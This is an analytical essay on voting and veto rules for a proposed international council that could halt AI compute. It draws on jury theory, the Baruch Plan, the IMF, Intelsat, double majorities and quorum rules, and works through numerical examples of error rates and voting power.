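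If any one signer can halt global AI compute, the most alarmed signer decides. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the reverse problem arises when one member can block something that needs everyone's cooperation, as with the veto in the UN Security Council. If a halt requires unanimous agreement, the least worried member therefore decides. Bostrom and colleagues add that the problem is milder when the group can undo the action. That is a reason to worry more about a lone optimist blocking a halt than a lone alarmist imposing one, since a wrongful halt is easier to undo than a wrongful failure to halt.

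The first of the three proposed remedies is for the agents to share their data and reasoning before anyone acts. But people who have seen the same facts often still disagree, and some facts are dangerous to share.

The second is for each agent to allow for the curse when judging its own evidence. An agent whose action matters only when nobody else acts should ask what it would believe if everyone else had decided against acting. In one version of their model, a sole agent should act whenever its estimate is above zero, but the threshold rises to 0.54 with two agents and 1 with four. For the three signers, one alarm and two reports of nothing unusual multiply the odds of danger by 3.5 × 0.375 × 0.375, or 0.49, so the combined evidence points slightly toward safety.

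The third remedy is to defer to the group. Agents could follow existing laws, hold a majority vote, or act on how they think such a vote would go. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove the bias. In the paper's five-agent example, majority voting leads to results almost as good as if the agents knew the true value.

Signers who followed this advice would turn a rule that lets any one of them halt compute into an informal 2-of-3 rule. The founders could write a 2-of-3 rule from the start, unless they wanted one signer to be able to halt compute in a week when someone has bribed, threatened or hacked the other two. *When Consensus Acquits*, an undated working paper on courts, deals with judges whom an outsider may have captured. Captured and honest courts are hardest to tell apart when the verdict is unanimous, so the best rule can be to distrust unanimity.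 The paper's example is the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which acquitted a defendant whom every judge had voted to convict. Three signatures are similarly weak evidence of safety if one government or company can pressure all three signers.

Bostrom and colleagues also concede that history does not clearly support them. Much progress came from people who defied their peers, and Daniel Ellsberg would probably not have leaked the Pentagon Papers if he had first imagined a vote among everyone with access to them. A forum post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, builds its objection on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that strong pressure to conform may have been holding too many people back. A signer about to stop the world's AI chips alone would face enormous pressure to conform, which could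 cancel out much of the curse.

### Voting against one's own evidence

The figures so far assume that members vote according to the evidence they have seen. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) shows that this may not be sensible under unanimity, even for jurors who all want the correct verdict. If a conviction needs every vote, a juror's vote changes the outcome only when all the others have voted to convict. A juror with private doubts may therefore vote to convict, reasoning that in that case the other 11 jurors saw signs of guilt.

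The same reasoning applies to three signers who must all agree to halt. Suppose the chance of danger is 5% and a missed halt is 19 times as bad as a wrongful one. The odds of danger are then 1 to 19, which exactly offsets the difference in harm, so a signer should want a halt whenever the evidence favors danger. Now suppose one signer has seen nothing alarming. Its vote matters only if the other two vote to halt. If they are honest, their evidence multiplies the odds of danger by 3.5 each and its own multiplies them by 0.375, for a combined factor of about 4.6. The signer should therefore vote to halt.

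If every signer always did this, votes to halt would carry no information and the reasoning would collapse. The stable outcome lies in between. Signers who saw nothing vote to halt with a probability s that leaves them indifferent between the two votes:

0.375 × [(0.7 + 0.3s) ÷ (0.2 + 0.8s)]² = 1

The solution is s ≈ 0.37. Each signer then votes to halt 81% of the time when there is danger and 50% of the time when there is none. The table gives the results for all three rules when signers vote strategically.

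| Rule | Halt when there is danger | Wrongful halt when there is none |
|---|---|---|
| All three must agree to halt | 53.4% | 12.3% |
| Any two can halt | 78.4% | 10.4% |
| Any one can halt | 90.8% | 40.1% |

Requiring unanimity to halt now does worse than 2 of 3 on both counts. It produces more wrongful halts, though it seemed to protect against them, because signers vote to halt more freely when they know their colleagues can block a halt. The figures for the 2-of-3 rule do not change, because a signer's vote matters only when the other two disagree. Their evidence then nearly cancels out, so each signer does best to vote on its own evidence.

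Feddersen and Pesendorfer also found that a larger jury can convict more innocent people under unanimity. The same happens in the chip example when the number of signers rises from three to 15 and the costs stay the same. Under unanimity, strategic voters wrongly halt 19% of the time, up from 12%, and still catch only 55% of dangers. Under a 7-of-15 rule, where honest voting is stable, they catch 98.5% of dangers and wrongly halt 1.8% of the time.

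The rule is to blame for this, not the strategic voters. It lets one mistaken member override everyone else, and voters can only partly correct for that. Strategic voters do less expected harm than honest voters would under the same unanimity rule, because they catch more dangers. Signers who hold back when any one of them can trigger a halt are likewise making the calculation that Bostrom and colleagues recommend.

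Whether honest voting is stable when a halt requires unanimity depends on the size of the group. With three signers, it is stable if the chance of danger is 5% and a wrongful halt is as bad as a missed one, but with 15 it almost never is. If the other 14 states were voting honestly, a state that had seen no sign of danger should still vote to halt unless a wrongful halt were about 800,000 times as bad as a missed one.

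### Discussion and repeated votes

Real jurors talk before they vote, and if they cannot agree, the result is usually a mistrial rather than an acquittal, and prosecutors can try the case again. In *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997), a working paper that became a journal article in 2000, Peter Coughlan added each of these features to the model separately. In each case, he found general conditions under which honest voting is stable and unanimity makes fewer errors than any other rule.

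Suppose three honest signers must agree unanimously either to halt or to continue, and a split vote is a mistrial, after which they gather fresh evidence and vote again. When there is danger, they all vote to halt in 34.3% of rounds and all vote to continue in 2.7%, so they eventually reach the right decision in 34.3 ÷ 37, or 93%, of cases. When there is no danger, they all vote to halt in 0.8% of rounds and all vote to continue in 51.2%, so they eventually halt wrongly in 0.8 ÷ 52, or 1.5%, of cases. Both figures are much better than those of a single 2-of-3 vote.

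The improvement comes from the extra evidence, but the process takes an average of 2.7 rounds when there is danger. A court can leave a verdict open while it waits for a new trial, but the chips must either run or stand idle while the signers deliberate. If they run and the council votes weekly, a fast-moving danger may be over before the signers agree. If they stand idle, repeated split votes keep compute halted even though nobody approved a halt.

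Discussion could help more quickly. If signers weigh the two mistakes alike and honestly share what they have seen, they should all want the same decision, and the threshold hardly matters. But states weigh the mistakes differently, and some would withhold alarming results about their own companies. Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, quotes Feddersen as saying that unanimity does not seem to promote discussion as well as some had thought.

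Laboratory experiments support parts of both arguments. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey put people into groups of three or six, gave each person private evidence, and required either a majority or unanimity for the equivalent of a conviction. Some groups could deliberate first. Under unanimity, a large fraction of people voted to convict even though their own evidence pointed to innocence, roughly as the theory predicts. Contrary to the theory, the groups made fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule, probably because people vote erratically and a single stray vote to acquit prevents a unanimous conviction.

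Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv (2011) compared simple majority, two-thirds and unanimity rules in groups whose members had either shared or conflicting interests. Without discussion, the three rules led to clearly different decisions. When members could talk freely, the differences shrank, decisions improved under every rule, and people mostly revealed their private evidence truthfully. Delegates with instructions from their governments would probably be less candid than laboratory subjects playing for small sums. Still, the results suggest that a council may gain more from a well-run discussion before the vote than from moving its threshold by one or two votes.

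### Majority rule with a separate veto

Under unanimity, a member who votes no out of doubt also blocks the proposal. Laurent Bouton, Aniol Llorente-Saguer and Frédéric Malherbe (2018) propose a system in which members can vote yes, vote no or cast a veto, and a proposal passes if it has a majority and no vetoes. Members who share the group's aims can then vote on their evidence, as they would under majority rule, because a mistaken no vote does little damage. A member whom the proposal would harm whatever the evidence can still veto it. Bouton and colleagues conclude that this system combines the good judgement of a majority with the protection unanimity gives minorities.

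Three signers deciding whether to halt in this way would do as well as under the 2-of-3 rule as long as nobody used the veto. But Bouton and colleagues study groups that want a change only if it benefits every member. A leading AI country may judge that a justified halt would leave it worse off, and it would then veto the halt.

The idea suits a renewal vote better. Chips could keep running if at least two of three signers approved and none cast a formal veto. A signer with mild doubts could then vote no without stopping the world's compute, while one with proof of danger could stop it alone. Votes would partly reflect how sure each signer is, which an ordinary yes-or-no vote doesn't show. This would work only if signers kept the veto for strong evidence, which the rule itself wouldn't make them do.

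### Consensus at the autonomous weapons talks

A determined objector can block a decision under consensus just as it can under a formal unanimity rule. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified, works by consensus. In November 2026, states met under the convention in Geneva to discuss weapons that select and attack targets without human control. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting to negotiate an agreement on these weapons. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting those negotiations.

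The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* reports that the conference ended with an agreement to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules. According to Mother Jones, nearly 100 countries had pushed for the quick adoption of binding rules, while arms producers including the United States, Israel and Russia opposed them. The supporters could probably have won under a two-thirds rule, which would have required 86 of the 128 parties.

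Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons might not have gained much by winning, because such a treaty does little if the countries that build the weapons stay out. Consensus at least keeps those countries in the negotiations. Governments that tire of waiting can negotiate elsewhere, as supporters of a ban on landmines did to obtain a treaty in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it. A halt on AI compute that left out the United States and China would defeat its purpose.

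The result in Geneva depended as much on the default, which was no new restrictions, as on the voting rule. Countries that opposed restrictions had only to object. A council that needed consensus to halt AI chips would give the same advantage to the countries with the most chips. If it instead needed consensus to keep the chips running, those countries would need everyone else's agreement, and any one of the nearly 100 states on the other side could refuse.

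### The Baruch Plan

The United States tried to remove the veto from the control of an earlier dangerous technology, nuclear energy. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, its delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all potentially dangerous nuclear activity. He demanded that no state be able to veto its own punishment for breaking the rules. Otherwise, a permanent member of the Security Council could have violated the agreement and then blocked any action against itself. The United States, the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the controls were working.

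The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded within days. He wanted states to ban and destroy atomic weapons first, and to leave enforcement to the Security Council with the veto intact. The Soviet Union had few allies at the UN, so without a veto it could in practice have been outvoted by a majority led by the United States, as happened in the Commission's vote that December. Ten members approved a report based on the American plan, and only the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan then stalled in the Security Council, where the Soviet Union still had its veto.

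Baruch needed the consent of the country whose veto he wanted to remove. The founders of a chip council would face the same obstacle with the United States and China. He also had no way to enforce a majority decision against a great power short of sanctions or war. Governed chips might give the council a way if the locks held, since it would only have to withhold a signature.

A renewal vote also avoids the veto problem that worried Baruch. A violator with a veto can block a decision to punish it, but it cannot stop other members from refusing to renew. The Security Council made a similar arrangement for Iran in 2015, under which old sanctions would return unless it voted to keep them lifted. With a shared signature, though, members that refused to renew would stop their own chips along with the violator's.

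### A council of two

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed recent draft of a treaty to halt advanced AI, gives the United States and China each a veto. Scher and colleagues wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US AI safety organization. The two countries are the only initial members of the treaty's Executive Council, where all "proactive" decisions need consensus and a proposal without it fails. Either member can also veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would track chips and maintain the technical limits.

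With two members, every majority rule amounts to unanimity, as in Miotti's treaty at its start, so the founders can choose only whether a decision needs both members or just one. The draft uses both options:

- Training runs above 10²⁴ operations are illegal, so stopping them needs no vote.
- Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. Either can refuse.
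- Both countries must agree to any lasting change in these limits, whether it makes them stricter or looser.

If each country has the error rates of the three signers, the inspectors stop a dangerous run 91% of the time and a safe one 36% of the time. The Council agrees to a needed restriction 49% of the time and to a needless one 4% of the time. A low chance of agreement is less worrying here than in Geneva, because a deadlock leaves the ban in place.

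The deadlock becomes dangerous if a fixed limit weakens over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given AI capability threefold each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ operations after two years would achieve what took 9 × 10²⁴ at the start, so the Council would have to cut the limit to about a ninth to keep its original effect. The draft restricts research to slow this progress. It also allows the head of the technical agency to change the limits immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both countries approve it.

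Once a training run has begun, the agency can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. As Article III is written, either Council member could veto that order, even to protect one of its own companies. The same problem affects punishment for violations, which Baruch cared about most. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the Council may confirm a violation and then call for sanctions or require a state to give up hardware. If that counts as a proactive decision, China would have to approve any finding against itself.

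The draft lets states act without the Council. If they have credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence, they may impose sanctions and, as a last resort, carry out limited cyber or military attacks on the facilities. The Council reviews such attacks, but under its consensus rule the attacker could block any finding against itself. This gives each superpower some protection against the other's veto, but it also makes force part of how the agreement works.

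Other countries that join have no vote, although the Council may invite some of them to its debates and show them sensitive information. Scher and colleagues want changes to require few parties so that the agreement stays flexible, and MIRI accepts that the Council may never grow beyond two members. At the same error rates, adding a third member with a veto would cut the chance of agreeing to a needed restriction from 49% to 34%, and with five veto-holding members it would fall to 17%. Five members deciding by simple majority would agree to a needed restriction 84% of the time and a needless one 6% of the time, but the United States and China would have to accept that they could be outvoted.

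## Weighted voting

In February 2026 the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to approve the 40 members of a new scientific panel on the effects and risks of AI. AP reported that the United States and Paraguay voted no, while China, Russia and US allies in Europe and Asia voted yes. Although the panel's job is to provide scientific advice, the US delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called it a "significant overreach" and said her country would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence.

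The United States has roughly three quarters of the world's AI compute. It lost the vote on the panel, where 98% of the votes cast were in favor. In a chip council with one vote per state, it could lose by a similar margin, and an ordinary supermajority requirement would not prevent that. If votes were proportional to compute, it could outvote all the other countries combined.

Weighting votes by compute favors the states that would lose the most from a halt and whose cooperation the council needs most. Weighting them by population reflects the danger that a runaway AI poses to people everywhere, including in countries with no data centers. Founders could also give more votes to the states that pay for the council, or to those that are best at judging danger. The choice greatly affects how many votes the two leading AI powers get.

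| Basis for votes | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per UN member | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Population | about 4% | about 17% |
| Contributions to the UN's regular budget, 2025–2027 | 22% | 20% |
| AI compute acquired since 2022 | 72% | about 10% |

The compute figures are estimates from *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research organization Epoch AI, and include the chips that China makes itself.

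### Weight and power

A member's *voting weight* is the number of votes it casts, and its *voting power* is its ability to change the result. A member can have votes but no power, as Luxembourg did from 1958 to 1972 in the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the EU. The six members had 4, 4, 4, 2, 2 and 1 votes, and a proposal from the Community's Commission needed 12 of the 17 to pass. Luxembourg's single vote could change the result only if the others cast exactly 11 votes for a proposal, which was impossible because they all had even numbers of votes.

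The *Banzhaf index*, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, measures a member's power by counting the winning groups that would lose without that member. Suppose a chip council has four members: the United States with 75 votes, China with 15, the EU with 5, and a fourth member with 5 that votes on behalf of all other countries. These votes roughly match the shares of compute in *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG. Epoch AI similarly estimated that, in May 2025, about three quarters of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters was in the United States and 15% was in China.

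If a decision needs 85 votes, five groups can carry it.

| Winning group | Votes | Members it cannot lose |
|---|---|---|
| United States, China | 90 | United States, China |
| United States, EU, others | 85 | United States, EU, others |
| United States, China, EU | 95 | United States, China |
| United States, China, others | 95 | United States, China |
| All four | 100 | United States |

The United States is essential to five groups, China to three, and the EU and the others to one each. That makes ten in total, so their shares of power are 50%, 30%, 10% and 10%. The same count for other thresholds gives the following results.

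| Votes needed | United States (75) | China (15) | EU (5) | Others (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 to 75 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 76 to 80 | 70% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 81 to 85 | 50% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| 86 to 90 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 91 to 95 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 96 to 100 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The United States can decide alone under a simple majority or a two-thirds threshold. Raising the threshold from 85 to 86 votes takes away all the power of the two smallest members, because they and the United States together have only 85. At 86, a decision needs both the United States and China, whose combined votes are enough to pass it. Small states that ask for a higher threshold to protect themselves can therefore lose all influence over the outcome.

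The index treats every combination of yes and no votes as equally likely, which describes rival states poorly. If the United States and China never voted on the same side, the only group that could reach 85 would be the United States, the EU and the others. The two smallest members would each have a veto in practice, despite an index of 10%. At a threshold of 86, no decision would pass.

### One veto, two effects

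The blocking-group formula also works for weighted votes. With 100 votes and a threshold of 85, it takes 16 votes to block a decision, so the United States can block alone, while China, with 15, is one vote short.

The other three members have only 25 votes between them, which is too few to pass either a halt or a renewal without the United States. The United States can therefore keep the world's chips running against the wishes of everyone else in a halting vote, or stop them alone in a renewal vote. At a threshold of 86, China can do both as well, so a state with 15% of the compute could switch off the other 85% by voting against renewal.

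Under a renewal vote, the United States could impose a halt by itself unless the founders set the threshold at 25 or lower, which would let the other three members renew without it. At that threshold, the United States could also renew alone, however dangerous the others thought its systems were. A member with 75% of the votes can, at any threshold, either impose a halt or prevent one by itself, and it can do both at thresholds from 26 to 75.

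One country has been able to veto the most important decisions of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) for decades. Each member has one vote for every 100,000 special drawing rights (the Fund's unit of account) in its quota, which is roughly its financial stake, plus an equal share of the "basic votes", which make up 5.502% of the total and help small countries a little. Most decisions need only a majority of the votes cast, but the most important, such as changing the quotas, need 85% of the total voting power. The United States has about 16.5% and is the only country with more than 15%, so only it can block these decisions alone.

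In 1978, the members raised the threshold for amending the Fund's founding agreement from 80% to 85%, as the US share was falling below the level needed for a veto. An amendment also needs the support of three fifths of the member countries.

A chip council might well use weighted voting too. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees are proposed security features that would let chips enforce rules agreed by several states. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider letting states with unequal numbers of votes change those rules by supermajority. They also think some multinational companies might have enough leverage to negotiate a vote.

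They doubt that the major states would accept being outvoted. The other members could agree on a rule that slowed down the type of chip or model that one state mainly used, perhaps to force it to share its technology. No technical check could guarantee that new rules were neutral, so Aarne and Petrie think major states would have "a significant incentive" to insist on enough votes to block them. (They put this at n − k votes, which is one too few. With 100 votes and a threshold of 85, it would give China a veto at 15 votes that it would not really have.)

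They also see the case against a veto. A supermajority that can overrule any single state might prevent one country from gaining too much power through AI, and states might accept this rule if they did not know which of them would be overruled. This argument seems unlikely to persuade the United States while it holds most of the compute, since it can easily guess that the others would want to restrain it.

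Aarne and Petrie mainly discuss changes to rules, where a veto leaves the old rules in place. In a renewal vote, a veto would not protect a major state from a halt. The state would need enough votes to renew by itself, and if both the United States and China had that many, a halt would require both to refuse renewal.

### Measuring compute

Weights based on compute would give governments a reason to argue over every estimate. Suppose the council replaced the round figures with Epoch AI's latest ones, 72% for the United States and 10% for China, and split the remaining 18% equally between the EU and the others. At a threshold of 85, the United States would need any two of the other three members. It would have 40% of the power, and the other three would have 20% each. China would lose a third of its power, while the EU and the others would double theirs.

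Weighting votes by number of chips instead of computing power would give China a larger share. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the computing power, because it relies more on less powerful chips, 何 reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (2026), an article on Epoch AI's data. If a decision required 85% of the vote, China could therefore veto it only if votes were weighted by number of chips.

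The Chinese total is also very uncertain. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used earlier Epoch AI data, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. (One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100.) The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* arrives at a total of about 2.8 million by two separate methods, but describes the figure as very unlikely to be accurate to much better than a factor of ten.

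Weighting votes by compute would reward honest reporting, since China could claim votes for smuggled chips only by declaring them. But it would also reward countries for building more data centers, even though the council may need to shut them down.

Governments would also have to agree on which country each chip counts toward. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own about 71% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI, and they run data centers abroad. ChinaTalk's total includes foreign chips that Chinese users use remotely. A chip in Malaysia that an American company owns and a Chinese company rents could count toward the votes of Malaysia, the United States or China.

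### Square roots

The British scientist Lionel Penrose proposed a way to narrow the gap between large and small countries in 1946, when governments were setting up the UN. He wanted every person in the world to have the same influence over an assembly in which each country's delegate follows the majority at home. In a country with N voters who each vote yes or no at random, the chance that one person's vote decides the national result is about

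√(2 ÷ (πN))

If voters choose independently and are equally likely to vote either way, one person's chance of deciding how their country's delegate votes is about 0.08% in a country with a million voters and about 0.008% in one with 100 million. A person in the larger country has a tenth of the influence on the delegate, so that delegate needs ten times as much power in the assembly to give each person equal influence, even though the population is 100 times as large. A country's voting power should therefore grow with the square root of its population.

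Under square-root weighting, China would have about twice the voting power of the United States because it has about four times as many people. The argument for these weights assumes that people in the same country vote independently of each other. If they tend to agree, as they might on whether to stop a foreign rival's AI, the fair weights are closer to being proportional to population. Poland campaigned for square-root weights in the EU in 2007, but the other governments chose a different system.

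Penrose's reasoning assumes that each delegate represents the opinions of a population, so it does not apply to compute. Square roots could still serve as a compromise between equal votes and votes in proportion to compute. The square roots of 75, 15, 5 and 5 are 8.66, 3.87, 2.24 and 2.24, which gives the United States 50.9% of the votes, China 22.8%, and the EU and the others 13.1% each. At a simple majority, the United States would still decide alone. At two thirds, the shares of power would be 50%, 30%, 10% and 10%, the same as at a threshold of 85 with the original weights.

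With Epoch AI's latest figures and the same equal split of the remainder, the US share of the votes drops to 48.1%. At a simple majority, the US would then need an ally to win, and the other three could outvote it together. A three-point revision in an estimate of its compute would cut its share of power from 100% to 50%.

### Intelsat and the cap

A council could instead limit the largest member's share directly, as Intelsat did. Intelsat was an international organization that owned and ran a global network of communications satellites. In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar suggest Intelsat as a model for a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks. They claim that Intelsat shows how the United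 States might agree to such a project, not that the project would be a good idea.

Under the interim agreements of 1964, votes depended on expected use of the system, which the members estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States began with 60.1%. The members also counted domestic calls of more than 2,000 kilometers, which raised the US share by including calls to places like Hawaii and Guam. A chip council should expect similar arguments over what counts as compute.

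Fourteen kinds of important decision required the votes of the United States plus another 12.5% of the total, which came to 72.6% at the start. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so the United States needed some European support. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the 12.5% requirement fell to 8.5% if the members had not agreed after 60 days. The Europeans could therefore delay those decisions for 60 days but not block them. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

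A similar fallback could stop a small group from blocking a halt indefinitely, but it would have to work much faster. Sixty days is more than eight weeks, and Buterin's scheme has a signing date every week.

As new members joined, the founders' shares of the votes shrank in proportion, but new members could together hold at most 17%. Forethought reports that this guaranteed the United States at least 50.5%, although 83% of its original 60.1% is only 49.9%. The United States would have kept its veto over important decisions with either share, but with 49.9% it could not have won a simple majority alone.

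The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the US share of the vote at 40%, however much it used the satellites. If the chip council did the same and divided the other 60% in proportion to compute, China would have 36% and the EU and the others 12% each. Under simple majority rule, the United States would need one ally, and the other three members together could outvote it. China would have no more power than the EU despite its extra votes, because either could form a majority with the United States, and a majority without the United States would require all three other members. The cap works only if the surplus votes go to other members. If the council simply canceled them, the weights would be 40, 15, 5 and 5, and the United States would still have 62% of the total.

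The United States accepted the loss of control partly because it expected its lead in satellites to shrink and cared most about the early decisions. MacAskill and Hadshar note that it might refuse a similar bargain over AI if it expected its dominance to grow. So far its share has been growing. 何 reports that the United States acquired 78% of new AI compute in the first half of 2026, compared with 72% over the whole period since 2022.

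### Double majorities

The EU and the Global Environment Facility (GEF), a fund that pays for environmental projects in developing countries, require a majority of both equal and weighted votes. In the Council of the EU, where national ministers vote on laws, a proposal from the Commission normally needs the support of 55% of the member states (15 of 27), representing at least 65% of the EU's population. A group blocking the proposal must include at least four states, so three large countries cannot stop it alone even if they have more than 35% of the population.

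The Global Environment Facility's council decides by consensus if it can. If it has to vote, a decision needs the support of 60% of the participating countries and of countries that together have given 60% of the total contributions. This protects both the developing countries, which are more numerous, and the rich countries, which provide most of the money.

Suppose such rules applied to a council of 15 states in which the United States has 75% of the members' total compute, China has 15%, and the other 13 share the remaining 10% equally. Either formula would require 9 of the 15 states. The compute requirement, whether 60% or 65%, could not be met without the United States, because the other 14 states have only 25%.

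A halt would need the votes of the United States and eight other states. This would protect small countries from a halt decided by the United States alone, and would protect the United States from being outvoted, as it can be in the General Assembly. But the council would probably fail to halt compute in many cases of real danger, particularly if the dangerous system were American.

A renewal vote would reverse the effect, because the chips would stop unless the council met both requirements. The United States could cause a halt alone, as could any seven of the smallest states, which together would have about 5% of the compute.

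Under the EU's requirement of at least four blocking states, the United States could stop the chips in a renewal vote only if three other states also refused. The seven small states could still stop them. In a halting vote, the same requirement would let 12 states impose a halt on the United States and two allies, even though the 12 had at most a quarter of the compute. The US government would be very unlikely to accept that.

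Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work-in-progress note by MacAskill, combines a double majority with features of Intelsat. The United States would hold 52% of the votes and could make most decisions alone, because they would need only a simple majority. Major decisions, such as which model weights to release and how to deploy the models, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members. With nine founders, the United States could block a major decision by itself, and so could any four founders, however few votes they had. If a pause in training counted as an ordinary decision, the United States could decide it alone.

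But MacAskill would also fit the project's data centers with kill switches that the leaders of all the founding countries could reach, to protect the others in case the United States tries to take over the data centers after creating AGI. If each leader could use the switches alone, New Zealand could halt the project as easily as the United States, and the voting weights would matter only for decisions to continue. The most alarmed of the nine would then decide, which is the unilateralist's curse again. MacAskill avoids this problem with the encrypted model weights, which could be unlocked only if two thirds of the founders agreed.

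### Weights for good judgement

Compute and population say little about whether a state can recognize a dangerous system. If the council's main aim is to reach the right decision, its best judges should have the most votes. Nitzan and Paroush published a formula for this in 1982. When members judge independently, and a member is right with probability p, the best weight for its vote is

log(p ÷ (1 − p))

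The formula follows from the same reasoning as the odds of danger in the 15-state example. A vote from a member who is right with probability p multiplies the odds in favor of its view by p ÷ (1 − p). Adding the logarithms of these factors is equivalent to multiplying the factors. A member who is right half the time gets no weight, because its vote carries no information. A member who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so its vote counts for the other side.

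Suppose one of five states is right 90% of the time, two are right 70% of the time, and two are right 60% of the time. Their weights, calculated with natural logarithms, are 2.20, 0.85, 0.85, 0.41 and 0.41. The most accurate state outvotes any three of the others but loses if all four disagree with it. If danger and safety are equally likely and both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the council is right 90.5% of the time with these weights and 84.4% of the time with equal votes.

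| How the five states decide | Council is right if the first state is right 90% of the time | Council is right if the first state is really right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 84.4% | 75.0% |
| Weights that assume the first state is right 90% of the time | 90.5% | 66.2% |
| Follow the first state alone | 90.0% | 60.0% |

Weighted voting does only slightly better than following the best judge, and it is risky if the wrong person is taken for the best judge. As the last column shows, if the supposed expert is right only 60% of the time, the weighted council does much worse than one with equal votes.

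A chip council would struggle to avoid that mistake, because estimating how often a state is right requires many past decisions with known correct answers. A state that is right 70% of the time will get 14 of 20 decisions right on average, but one that is right only 60% of the time has a one in four chance of doing at least as well. The council might never have even 20 usable cases, because real dangers should be rare, and after a halt nobody may find out whether the system was dangerous.

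The voting body could test national AI institutes on models with known flaws, or on short-term forecasts that could soon be checked. Good results would show technical skill, but a government can ignore its own institute when it votes. A record from routine cases would also be a poor guide to how a country would vote when a halt threatened its most valuable company.

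## Quorum and absent members

A state that expects to lose a vote can refuse to take part in it. Whether this works depends on the kind of quorum. A *participation quorum*, the kind described so far, counts everyone who takes part. An *approval quorum* requires yes votes from a minimum share of the whole membership. *Referendums in Europe*, a survey of the legal rules in European states, draws the same distinction for national votes, where the minimum is a share of the electorate.

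### Six members who win by staying away

One draft treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency to enforce limits on AI training runs, large computing clusters and risky research. Its executive council would have 15 members with one vote each. Five would be the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and the treaty's parties would elect the other ten for two-year terms. Two thirds of the members, or ten, would have to participate for a quorum. The council would seek consensus first and, if it found none after 24 hours, would decide by a majority of the members "present and voting".

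When exactly ten members attend and all of them vote, six votes carry a decision. The ten elected members could therefore meet without the United States, China or any other permanent member, and six of them could tighten the limits for everyone. If abstentions don't count as votes, as is usual, and seven of the ten abstain, a vote of two to one is enough.

The quorum can also let a minority of the council block a measure by staying away. Suppose nine members favor a tighter limit and six oppose it. If all 15 attend, the measure passes by 9 to 6. If the six stay away, the remaining nine are too few for a quorum and the measure fails.

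With n members and a participation quorum of m, n − m + 1 absences prevent a decision. Here, with 15 members and a quorum of 10, that is six. Opponents can therefore block a measure more easily by staying away than by voting against it, which takes eight members if everyone attends. If its opponents are willing to boycott, a measure needs ten supporters, although the treaty requires only a simple majority. The five permanent members would need one elected member to join their boycott. The 24-hour deadline doesn't prevent a boycott, because the vote that follows it also needs a quorum. Boycotters could also outlast an emergency order, since the head of the agency can tighten limits alone for only thirty days.

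A boycott can also backfire if only some opponents join it. Suppose eight members oppose a measure and seven favor it. If all fifteen attend, the measure fails by 8 to 7. If five opponents stay away and the other three attend, those three complete the quorum, and the measure passes by 7 to 3 although most of the council opposes it.

### Requiring eight yes votes

An approval quorum of eight yes votes, a majority of all 15 members, removes opponents' reason to stay away. Voting no, abstaining and being absent all have the same effect, because none of them adds a yes vote.

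| Yes | No | Absent | Result if ten must take part | Result if eight must vote yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6 | 0 | passes | passes |
| 9 | 0 | 6 | fails | passes |
| 7 | 3 | 5 | passes | fails |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | passes | fails |

A board with many abstentions could still pass resolutions under such a rule, but only narrowly. The rule would require 18 yes votes from the 35 members of the IAEA's Board of Governors, and the five resolutions on Iran received between 19 and 23.

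Requiring a fixed number of yes votes can make a measure harder to pass in an emergency, when a war, a cyberattack or a slow government may keep some members from voting. If ten members attend, three dissenters can block a measure that needs eight yes votes, while it takes five to block one that needs a simple majority of the votes cast. The table shows how this affects a halting vote if each member again has a 70% chance of recognizing danger.

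| Members present | Halt when there is danger: ten must take part, majority decides | Halt when there is danger: eight must vote yes |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| 12 | 88.2% | 72.4% |
| 10 | 85.0% | 38.3% |
| 9 | 0% | 19.6% |
| 8 | 0% | 5.8% |

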